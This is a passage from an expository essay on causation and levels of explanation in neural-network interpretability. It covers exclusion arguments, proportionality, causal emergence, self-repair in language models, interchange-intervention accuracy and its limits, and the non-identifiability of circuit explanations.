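The same reasoning implies that activations don't cause anything either, since they supervene on voltages in a chip, which in turn supervene on the behaviour of electrons. Ned Block pressed this point in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003). If physics has no bottom level, the reasoning implies that nothing at any level is a cause.

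List and Menzies dispute the third step, arguing that something can suffice for an effect without causing it. Taking a contraceptive pill suffices for a man not to become pregnant, but it makes no difference, because he would not have become pregnant without it. Kim had replied to critics that he meant causation as *production*, a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies answer that neither he nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose account he cites, explains what production is.

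The experiments in this field change something and record what follows, so they measure difference-making. An interchange intervention therefore cannot settle a dispute about production in Kim's sense. The idea of production still has some appeal for a neural network, because one can point to the multiplication that uses u₁, while none of the sums contains a quantity called "mismatch".

### Causes that fit their effects

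In his 1992 reply to Kim, Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon called Sophie who pecks only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet color is sufficient for the peck, but "the target was scarlet" is a poor account of the cause because it suggests that she would have ignored other shades of red. Yablo calls red the more *proportional* cause. *Proportionality* (2021) attributes to him the view that it is false here to say scarlet caused the peck, whereas Woodward reads him as not requiring a causal claim to be proportional in order to be true.

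Woodward thinks the claim about scarlet is true but leaves something out. He distinguishes causal explanations that are faulty because they include a dependence that doesn't exist from those that are faulty because they omit one that does. Under his version of proportionality, an explanation is better, other things being equal, if it more fully shows what the effect depends on.

Proportionality does not always favour the higher level. Someone could list every shade in the spectrum that makes Sophie peck and every shade that doesn't. The list is longer than "red", but it describes exactly the same dependence, so proportionality ranks the two equally.

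The coarser description is acceptable because of what Woodward calls *conditional irrelevance*. The details Y are irrelevant to an effect E, given X, if X and Y both make a difference to E but, once an intervention has fixed X, changes in Y that are compatible with that value of X make no further difference. For example, once the target is set to red, changing the shade of red makes no difference to the pecking.

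Woodward points out that this is much stronger than multiple realizability, because the effect must stay the same under all variation within the higher-level state. Showing that many activation patterns carry "mismatch" is therefore not enough to show that a researcher can ignore which pattern occurred.

In the equality network she can ignore it, because the next layer receives only the sums u₁ + u₂ and u₃ + u₄, so nothing later in the network differs between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The separation is rarely this clean in trained networks. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for partial autonomy, where the higher-level facts make some lower-level details irrelevant but not others.

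The relation also depends on the effect in question. Whether u₁ or u₂ is active doesn't change the answer, but someone who wants to read the order of the two objects from the middle layer needs to know which one is active.

Critics have objected that a complete lower-level theory always answers more what-if questions than a higher-level one, so Woodward's standard should favour physics every time. He replies that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on its causes, so an answer that exists only "in principle" does not explain anything yet. In the 1950s, for example, Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved.

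This reply is weaker for neural networks than for superconductors. Nobody can compute the stock market from particle physics, but anyone with the weights can run the network to answer almost any single question about its behaviour. Describing the algorithm has the advantage of showing what many of those answers have in common, but this matters less to a user who needs only a few of them.

Another objection is that proportionality would favour absurdly broad causes. If tickling also makes Sophie peck, the most complete cause might be "a red target or a tickle or anything else that works". For the equality network, the counterpart would be a single variable that is true whenever the network is in a state that leads to "no". Woodward replies that we should keep variables separate if we can set them separately, as we can with B₁ and B₂. The combined variable perfectly predicts the network's answer,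 but we cannot use it to work out what happens when someone changes B₁ and leaves B₂ alone.

### When one level excludes the other

List and Menzies put a stronger condition into the definition of a cause. On their account, F makes a difference to G if two counterfactuals hold:

(i) if F were present, G would be present;

(ii) if F were absent, G would be absent.

Two conditions must hold in all the closest possible situations, meaning those most similar to the actual one in relevant respects: (i) if the cause is present, the effect occurs, and (ii) if the cause is absent, the effect does not occur. The first rules out causes that are too general, and the second rules out causes that are too specific. If a drug cures every patient at 150 mg or more and nobody below that, then "a dose above 50 mg" fails (i) because 100 mg does not cure, and "a dose of exactly 150 mg" fails (ii) because 200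 mg also cures. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

We can apply this to the equality network when the first pair differs, the second pair matches and the answer is "no". Inputs can put the units u₁ and u₂ in three states.

| State of u₁ and u₂ | Value of B₁ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (the actual state) | different | no |
| 0, 1 | different | no |
| 0, 0 | same | yes |

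"B₁ is *different*" meets both conditions, since the first two states give "no" and the third gives "yes". "The units hold (1, 0)" meets the first but fails the second if (0, 1) is among the closest alternatives. In that case, only the higher-level property is a difference-maker. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, because a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one, which is the reverse of Kim's conclusion. It occurs when the higher-level relation is *realization-insensitive*, meaning the effect would still have occurred if the higher-level property had been realized slightly differently.

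A small change to the difference network makes the lower-level state, rather than the higher-level property, the difference-maker. The network has one unit, r, for "only the first switch is on" and another, s, for "only the second switch is on". Suppose we cut the link from s, so that the output equals r. The higher-level property "exactly one switch is on" no longer makes the difference, because it can hold while the output is 0. The lower-level state (r, s) = (1, 0) meets both conditions. List and Menzies call this *upwards exclusion*, and their example is a pigeon that pecks only at crimson. Woodward's conditional independence criterion, in *Downward Causation and Levels* (2020), can also favour the lower-level variable.

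Sometimes both levels make a difference. List and Menzies prove that this happens exactly when the higher-level property satisfies (i) and (ii) and the effect is absent from all the closest situations in which another state realises that property. Whether one level excludes the other therefore depends on the system and cannot be settled by analysing the word "cause" alone.

Which levels count as causes also depends on which alternatives count as closest. Researchers often *ablate* a unit, which means overwriting its activation with zero or an average value. Setting u₁ to zero changes (1, 0) to (0, 0) and the answer to "yes". If (0, 0) is the only closest alternative, "the units hold (1, 0)" passes condition (ii) after all, and both levels count as causes. If the researcher instead swaps in activations from other inputs to the same network, (0, 1) also becomes an alternative and the lower-level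 claim fails.

List and Menzies accept that the relevant comparison varies with context. They suggest that scientists in higher-level fields normally expect a causal claim to hold even when its properties are realised differently. An engineer debugging one set of weights has no reason to adopt this convention. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with them that Kim relies on a slanted conception of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on the distinction between properties that are sensitive to their realisation and those that are not. It is safest to report the comparison along with the cause, as in "(1, 0) rather than (0, 0)" or "different rather than same".

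### Can the higher level carry more causal information?

Erik Hoel and colleagues have made a bolder claim, that a higher-level description can have *more* causal power than the lower-level description of the same system. They call this *causal emergence*. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro*, measure it with *effective information*. The researcher sets the system to each of its n states equally often and asks how much, on average, each setting tells her about the next state:

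EI = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ [p(j|i) / p̄(j)]

Here p(j|i) is the probability that state j follows state i, and p̄(j) is the average of that probability over all the settings. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and from D it stays at D. If a researcher sets all four states equally often, each state comes next with an average probability of 1/4. Setting the system to A gives log₂[(1/3)/(1/4)] = 0.415 bits of information about the next state, and so does setting it to B or C. Setting it to D gives log₂[1/(1/4)] = 2 bits. The effective information is the average over the four states, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

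Merging A, B and C into one state gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Setting either one gives her log₂[1/(1/2)] = 1 bit of information, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information because it leaves out the random movement among A, B and C.

But the two calculations use different experiments. The researcher sets D a quarter of the time in the first and half the time in the second. The next table shows both calculations for the same experiment.

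| How often the researcher sets each state | Four-state description | Merged description |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| D half the time; A, B and C a sixth each | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. Neither row on its own shows emergence, because merging states can never increase the information when the distribution of interventions stays the same. *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory* (Eberhardt and Lee, 2022) traces the effect to averaging and to an even distribution that does not come from the system itself. *Causal Emergence from Effective Information* (Dewhurst, 2021) concludes that the measure supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, in which the higher-level intervention is more informative to us.

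The same effect appears in the equality network, which has no randomness. If the researcher sets (u₁, u₂) to each of its three states equally often, with the second pair matching, the answer is "no" two thirds of the time, and the effective information about the answer is 0.92 bits. If she instead sets B₁ to "same" and "different" equally often, the effective information is 1 bit. The extra 0.08 bits come only from choosing "same" more often, so she has learned nothing new about the network.

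In one reply, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), Hoel compares a higher-level description to a code that lets the user of a noisy telephone line get closer to the line's maximum capacity. In the four-state example, however, that maximum is 1 bit under either description, so the coarser description makes the capacity easier to reach but does not increase it.

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, examined more than a dozen other measures and found cases of emergence in all of them. The objection about distributions does not apply to all of this. However often the researcher chooses each setting, setting A makes any particular next state only one third likely, while setting the merged state makes its successor certain. But the second prediction is also easier, because it has two possible outcomes instead of four.

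*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) presents a revised theory that starts from axioms about causation and calculates what each scale contributes that the others do not. This suits systems with causal structure at several scales better than choosing a single best scale. The calculation still compares each cause with its alternatives, and someone has to decide how to weight them. For neural networks, these measures are best read as evidence about how economical a description is. They do not show that the algorithm has causal powers that the activations lack.

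### Networks that compensate for damage

A component can matter to a network's answer even though removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Consider a network with one input x, which is 0 or 1, and a built-in backup:

a = x, b = max(0, x − a), output = a + b

When x is 1, a is 1, b is 0, and a produces the output of 1. If a researcher sets a to 0, the output stays at 1 because b rises to 1, which can make a seem irrelevant. If she also holds b at 0, the output falls to 0, showing that a was producing it. The first experiment measures the *total effect* of a, and the second measures its *direct effect*.

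Language models can also compensate for the loss of a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, while a language model recalled facts. When they removed one, another compensated. Late layers of another type, which normally suppress the model's leading candidate for the next word, also helped offset the loss. The model had learned to compensate without dropout, a training technique that switches units off at random and might be expected to teach a network to develop backups.

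Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later extended this finding by removing single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. They found self-repair in several families and sizes of model, on ordinary training text as well as on selected tasks. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrected. Part of the repair came from a rescaling step near the output, which divides by the overall size of the activations and so magnifies whatever remains after a removal.

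A component can also compensate for the removal of others as a side effect of its usual job, without being a backup. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of a word when earlier parts of the model predict it too strongly and it already appears in the text. When the researchers removed those earlier parts, the head had less to suppress, which partly offset the drop in the correct answer's score. This mechanism explained 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

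On List and Menzies's definition, a component with a complete backup is not a difference-maker, because the effect would have occurred without it. They set such cases aside, but the backup network shows why the choice of level matters. The output would not have been 0 if only a had been 0, but it would have been 0 if neither a nor b had carried the input. The second claim is about a function that either unit can perform, and it remains true if one of them is lost.

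Self-repair in real networks supports this structural reading only partly. Because the repair is incomplete, removing a head usually changes the probability of the answer even when the top answer stays the same. An explanation of the exact probability therefore has to include the head, though an explanation of only the top answer may be able to omit it. An ablation can also put the network into a state that no input would produce, so compensation after damage may be weak evidence of how the intact network normally works. A researcher who finds that an ablation has no effect should therefore check the component's direct effect before leaving it out of the explanation.

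### Explanations from the pattern of connections

A *topological explanation* is a structural explanation that cites a mathematical property of how a system is connected, or a property of a shape that stretching and bending don't change, rather than an algorithm or a particular component. *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) applies a scheme by the philosopher Daniel Kostić. In this scheme, a system's topological property F explains its empirical property G if the system has both, if it would have lacked G had its topology been suitably different, and if citing F answers the question of why it has G.

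Rabiza's simplest case comes from Christopher Olah (2014). A network has to separate two classes of numbers. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Suppose each hidden layer has only one unit, whose activation function φ always rises with its input. The unit can stretch or reverse the number line, but A stays between the two halves of B, so no single threshold can separate the classes. Adding more one-unit layers does not help. A hidden layer with two units can solve the task if one unit switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2. The network then assigns a number to A if only the first unit is on.

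This explanation supports an unusually strong counterfactual. The one-unit network would have failed with any weights, after any amount of training, and on any chip that did the arithmetic correctly. Rabiza classes such explanations as non-causal because a mathematical impossibility, rather than a causal process, determines the outcome.

The mathematics shows only that a network with two or more units *could* classify the data accurately. Rabiza says that it *would*, but training may still fail to find the right weights. The argument that one unit is not enough covers every choice of weights, but it depends on the architecture, including the rule φ. If the unit squared its input, class A would give values up to 1/9 and class B values of 4/9 or more, so one unit would be enough.

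Most topological claims about trained networks have less causal evidence to support them. Rabiza reviews work by Corneanu and colleagues (2020), who predicted accuracy on new images from the topology of correlations between units, with errors of 4.6% to 8.45%. The prediction is useful, but nobody changed the topology to test whether accuracy would change too.

An experiment by Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019), also in Rabiza's review, comes closer. They had noticed that the first-layer filters of image networks tend to form a loop, which corresponds to edge detectors at every angle. They then trained networks on handwritten digits, with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop, fixed to random values, or left trainable. The networks with the ideal loop did best on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data.

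This result supports a claim about the effect of installing the loop. It does not show that removing a learned loop would do harm. The intervention also changed more than topology, since the ideal filters detect edges and random ones generally do not. By Woodward's standard, it is also an ordinary causal experiment on weights, with the change described in topological terms. Rabiza accepts that such features are hard to vary alone and calls many of the published cases candidate explanations.

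### Which level answers which question

A perfect causal match between an algorithm and a network applies to one trained network and a stated set of inputs. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues argue that we usually want to know more than this. We expect a child who has learned hierarchical equality with shapes and faces to manage it with arrows pointing up and down. The algorithm predicts this only if she converts the arrows into the values "same" and "different", which its later step uses. A network must also convert unfamiliar inputs into these values. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which causal variables found inside language models helped to predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task, such as prices in another currency.

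Further training raises a harder problem because its effects depend on facts that the algorithm leaves out. If we rescale unit q of the counting network by doubling what feeds it and halving its outgoing weight, the network's answers stay the same. But the usual training rule changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error, and rescaling alters those influences. With both switches on, one small training step shifts the output through q nearly twice as far in the original network as in the rescaled one. Two networks that run the same algorithm and agree on every input can therefore produce different outputs after one more training step.

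The table matches each change to the level of description that can answer for it.

| What if … | Level that answers | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| the network received a new input? | The algorithm | The network must turn the new input into values of the algorithm's variables. Otherwise, one has to run the weights. |
| someone edited an activation? | Representations and circuit; the algorithm too, if the edit matches a change in one of its variables | Later parts may compensate, so total and direct effects can differ. |
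| training continued? | The exact weights, with the training rule and the new data | Networks with the same algorithm may learn differently. |
| another architecture learned the task? | The function, if it succeeds; a topological argument may show that it cannot | A shared algorithm needs separate evidence from the other network. |
| the network used another number format? | Number format and software | The algorithm still answers if rounding preserves the distinctions it needs. If 0.99 rounds to 1, the equality network answers "yes" to everything. |

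## Why passing the causal test does not leave one explanation

Every claim that a physical system carries out a computation relies on a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states. If any mapping is allowed, the claim is empty. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, without limits on the mapping, any ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind, and John Searle made a similar argument about a wall in 1992.

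Suppose a traffic light's program goes from red to green, then to amber and back to red. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state at each of four moments. If we label the first and last states "red", the second "green" and the third "amber", the rock has run the program. With other labels, it would have run any other four-step program.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues observe that these *triviality arguments* treat a system's whole state as a single unit and place few constraints on the mapping. David Chalmers replied in 1996 with a stricter account, in which a computation's state has several components, each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations among these parts must mirror the program's rules. Suppose the traffic light also records whether a pedestrian has pressed the button. The rock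 would then need a part that holds this record, and changing that part would have to change which colour came next, but relabelling the rock's states does not give it such a part.

Alignment maps bring back the freedom of interpretation that Chalmers's standard was meant to limit, because they let researchers define a network's "parts" as coordinates of their own making. The standard seems well suited to neural networks when the parts are the network's own units, because these are separate and researchers can intervene on each one.

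### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The proof by Sutter and colleagues that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm rests on five assumptions:

1. One can number the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one setting of the activations that leads to it.
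4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The small network that rotates its two inputs and outputs whether both are 1 shows how the proof works. It outputs "true" if its middle units h₁ and h₂ add up to more than 1.8. An odd algorithm for the same task first checks whether the inputs are equal (call this variable E), then outputs "true" if they are equal and the first input is 1. We can build a map that makes this algorithm fit the network, even though the middle layer only rotates the inputs and nothing in it seems to compare them.

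| Inputs | h₁, h₂ | Value of E | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | equal | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.34 | different | 2, 2 |
| 0, 1 | −0.34, 0.94 | different | 3, 3 |
| 1, 1 | 0.60, 1.28 | equal | 4, 4 |

We first choose coordinates that each identify the whole input. We let the first coordinate represent E, with 1 and 4 meaning "equal" and 2 and 3 meaning "different". We leave the second coordinate spare.

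The second step deals with the swaps. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), replacing the first coordinate gives the pair (1, 2). No input produces this pair, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. The algorithm combines "equal" from the source with a first input of 1 from the base and answers "true". We therefore let (1, 2) stand for h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, which add up to 2, so the network also answers "true". Of the twelve mixed pairs like this one, three should lead to "true" and nine to "false", and infinitely many activation settings produce each answer. Once we have assigned activations to all twelve, the network and the algorithm agree on all sixteen swaps, and the IIA is 100%.

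The general proof repeats these steps layer by layer. No list, even an endless one, can contain all the real numbers, so an endless list of inputs still leaves enough unused activation settings for the mixed cases.

Some networks discard information and so don't meet the assumptions, which lets us rule out some algorithms for them. For example, the middle layer of the counting network holds p = 1 and q = 0 whichever single switch is on, so no map from that layer can give a variable that records whether the first switch is on. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely keep all the information about their input in every layer.

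That second proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so the result strictly applies to an idealised network, not to one running on a chip. The difference may be small, because even a hundred 16-bit activations have far more possible combinations than any test could cover.

### Perfect scores for networks that cannot do the task

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map and scored them on swaps held out of training. The simplest kind leaves the activations unchanged and looks for suitable groups of units. The second is linear, as in distributed alignment search. The third is a *reversible network*, a neural network that is one-to-one, meaning its output always determines its input. Adding layers makes this third kind of map more complex.

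They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with a three-layer network that was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the two-verdict algorithm again fitted the third layer much worse than the first. When a ten-layer reversible network replaced the linear maps, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly. The earlier finding that the match holds only in the first layer therefore depends on using linear maps, and does not establish where the network compares the pairs under other ways of describing its activations.

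They also tried the two-verdict algorithm on the first layer of an untrained network with random weights. In the best of five attempts, the most complex map scored over 80%, where guessing would score about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, did not fit, scoring about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, because other tests suggested that the layers do retain the first object's identity. Geiger and colleagues' description of the unnatural maps in these experiments as strikingly hard to find is true only of this algorithm, since training found good maps for the other two.

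The second task was to complete a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, with the right name, as the circuit in GPT-2 Small does. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the small trained models that never learned the task.

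No map can correct a model's ordinary answers, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. The perfect scores must therefore come from swaps between different sentences. In those swaps, the map can turn the mixed coordinates into whatever activations make the model's remaining layers produce the right name, so the map itself does part of the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, do this.

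They also followed the largest model through training, and it began to manage the task at around step 3,000. The maps' scores changed as follows.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Almost perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip around step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
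| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

Training clearly changes something, since a simple map is enough afterwards but not before. But the change does not show up at all in the eight-layer map's score. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score.

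### Many explanations of one small network

Many explanations can also pass ordinary tests even without complicated maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether explanations of neural networks are *identifiable*, meaning that only one fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three units each and performs the familiar task of reporting whether exactly one of two switches is on.

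They searched in two ways. In the first, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that still gave the right answers. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND, that fitted the unit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

In the second search, they started from two hand-picked algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. Even after leaving out placements that a broader one already covered, they found 159 with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. The causal test therefore did not settle which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

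An appendix lists the 24 possible readings of one circuit from a second network trained on the same task. The circuit has two units in each hidden layer. Here are two of the readings in words.

| Unit | One reading | A rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, unit 1 | Not both are on | Not both are on |
| First layer, unit 2 | Neither is on | Neither is on |
| Second layer, unit 1 | Both or neither are on | Both are on |
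| Second layer, unit 2 | Not both are on | Exactly one is on |
| Output | The opposite of unit 1 | A copy of unit 2 |

On the first reading, the answer comes from unit 1 of the second layer and unit 2 is irrelevant. On the second reading, it is the other way round.

The thresholds in the appendix show how both explanations can fit. Each second-layer unit has a low, middle or high level of activation, depending on how many switches are on. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to sort the three levels into two groups, and she can draw the line in either of two gaps. Much of the disagreement comes from insisting on yes-or-no variables. A description that gave each unit three values, "none", "one" and "both", would not require this choice.

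Interventions could also decide between these two readings. If a researcher swaps unit 2's activation between inputs with different answers, the output should stay the same under the first reading and change under the second, so at least one reading must be wrong. The 45,543 readings only had to fit the activations that occur on real inputs, which is a weaker requirement than passing an interchange test. Some of the 24 readings differ only in what a unit would do if "neither is on" were true and "not both are on" were false, which cannot happen. The total therefore overstates the number of serious rivals.

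The 159 placements are stronger evidence because they did pass an interchange test. The counting network, which outputs p − 2q, shows how two different algorithms can both pass. We count any output above one half as "yes". If p stands for "at least one is on" and q for "both are on", every swap of p or q gives the answer predicted by the algorithm "at least one, but not both". We can also rotate the coordinates so that one of them is proportional to p − 2q. This coordinate already contains the final answer, and every swap along it fits a different algorithm, which computes the answer in one step in the middle layer and then copies it to the output. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100%, and neither needs anything more complicated than a rotation.

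The first explanation is more useful because only it predicts what happens when someone changes q and leaves p alone. But a researcher who tested only the second would have found nothing wrong with it.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation, and the circuit counts are too low because the search skipped the denser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

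Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The number may have fallen because a network trained on more gates has fewer spare units for each one.

The experiments provide little direct evidence about large language models, which are far too big to search this way. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and searched its last few layers, which had three units each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of these layers. Each can be combined with all of the earlier layers to form a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 as well. Anyone who expects the problem to disappear in much larger models would need to explain why.

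### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the odd equality algorithm for the rotated network. With a linear map, the sum h₁ + h₂ after a swap is one contribution from the source plus another from the base. For the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 0), the algorithm outputs "true", so the base's first input would have to contribute more than 1.8. For the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 1), it outputs "false", so the same contribution could be at most 1.2, and no linear map can satisfy both conditions.

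Geiger and colleagues list studies that successfully used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar, mostly in language models. They knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found such storage in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. When these networks learned to repeat a list of symbols, the direction of the activations recorded each symbol's identity, and their size recorded its position in the list.

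Researchers also disagree about what counts as linear. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues treat this as evidence against linear storage, while Geiger and colleagues classify the same work as showing linear features with more than one dimension. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a linear map can isolate the plane containing the circle, but the days do not lie along a straight line in that plane.

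The usual argument for linear maps is that the next layer can easily read whatever they isolate. This depends on the substrate, so it holds for today's architectures but may not hold for others. In neuroscience, where linear maps are also common, some researchers consider them too permissive and others too restrictive.

Sutter and colleagues also point out that a method that assumes linear storage cannot easily test whether storage is linear. They find it suggestive that the linear score followed the Pythia model's accuracy so closely, but say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. The two algorithms that fit the counting network show that linear maps can still leave more than one explanation.

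### Penalising complexity

A researcher could instead allow any map but penalize it for complexity. The Pythia results suggest how this might work, since only a complex map aligned the algorithm with the model before training, but a simple one was nearly enough afterwards. The complexity of the simplest map that reaches a given score therefore provides information that the score alone does not.

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may memorise the right answers. Researchers proposed several remedies, according to Sutter and colleagues, but none settled the debate. These included measuring how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy and complexity together, and preferring the probe that allows the shortest total description of the data.

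The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much extra accuracy should justify an extra layer. If one map scores 95% with two layers and another scores 100% with eight, their ranking depends on the size of the penalty per layer, which the theory of causal abstraction does not determine. The measure also depends on the chosen family of maps. A map that needs eight layers in a reversible network might be short in another mathematical language, so using the penalty means assuming that the family reflects what is easy or natural for the network under study.

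Comparing the trained model with a randomly initialised one avoids part of this difficulty. If a map reaches 100% on the random model, a score of 100% on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. This comparison rules out the eight-layer results without an exchange rate, but it does not help to choose between two algorithms that both score higher on the trained model than on the random one.

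Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments either. They ask whether a researcher should dismiss a completely different account because it uses one more unit. They see more promise in a fuller version of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out.

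### Predicting new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept even unnatural maps as showing that a network implements an algorithm. Like Woodward, they judge a causal explanation by the control it gives and the what-if questions it answers. An unnatural map does very well by that standard because it gives perfect control over the tested cases and lets a researcher change one variable without disturbing the others. But they hold that some true claims of implementation don't explain much, because we usually also want to know what the network will do with untested inputs.

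This requirement rules out maps that work as lookup tables. The map for the odd equality algorithm is in effect a list of sixteen entries. If we replace the switches with dimmers and set both to one half, the list has no entry for that case, and we could add any entry we liked.

In Sutter and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the learned maps did well on new examples that resembled the ones used to fit them, but IIA was low when the test examples used a different set of names. Testing on a random sample of held-back examples is therefore not enough. The test inputs should differ from the fitting inputs in some respect that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the choice of names here.

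Experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) with prices in other currencies support using prediction as a criterion. According to Geiger and colleagues, these experiments used only linear maps, and the variables they found helped predict the models' behaviour even where the changed inputs could mislead other prediction methods. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had fitted the new input into an algorithm they already used. The experiments do not show that only linear maps could pass.

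We can also choose between explanations that fit the original inputs equally well by comparing their predictions on new ones. If we read the counting network as checking "at least one, but not both", and treat a dimmer below one half as off, then two dimmers at 0.3 should give "no". If we read it as adding up its inputs and subtracting twice any excess over one, the same dimmers should give 0.6, which is above one half and so means "yes". The network outputs 0.6, so the second reading is right.

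The criterion also depends on the substrate. Geiger and colleagues argue that a network is likely to fit unfamiliar inputs into an algorithm only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something the network uses. They suggest that linear maps often work for this reason, but cite research from 2026 on more complicated geometries that models form naturally. They expect the right class of maps to vary with the type of system and the task. Finding the right class may require studying how the system learns.

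The criterion also has no obvious stopping point, because someone has to decide which new inputs still belong to the task, and most tasks have vague boundaries. An algorithm that carries over to new names may fail on new sentence patterns, and it's unclear how many such failures would show that the network never used it. If two explanations predict the same behaviour on every relevant input, the criterion can't choose between them, and interventions would have to distinguish them.

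### Accepting several explanations

The last reply is to stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so.

The theorem about unrestricted maps looks less damaging from this point of view. Geiger and colleagues suggest reading its proof as a recipe for controlling a network in the terms of any suitable algorithm. They compare it to results showing that any agent with a certain kind of successful behaviour must contain some matching internal structure. We can learn from such results what success requires, but not how the agent represents anything. The recipe may also be impossible to follow in practice.

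The same question arose in a dispute about distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing part of a network's activations can alter its behaviour through a normally dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misdescribes how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed researchers to predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues see this as a dispute about the purpose of explanation. An explanation can help researchers control a behaviour without describing how the network ordinarily produces it, because an intervention can work through a different mechanism.

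A user can accept every explanation that passed the test without assuming anything about the substrate, as long as she does only what the test covered. Accepting them all becomes risky when she changes the network itself. An engineer who wants a smaller network can keep any one of the 85 circuits and delete the rest. But if she wants to remove the behaviour and deletes only one circuit, another may still produce it.

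## One algorithm or several: networks that learn modular addition

Since 2023, researchers have debated whether small networks that learn modular addition share one algorithm or use several. The task is simple enough that researchers can write the rival algorithms as formulas and compare them with trained networks.

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to n − 1, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by n, written (a + b) mod n. It gives each possible answer c a score, called a *logit*, and outputs the c with the highest one. There are only n² possible input pairs, so researchers usually train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

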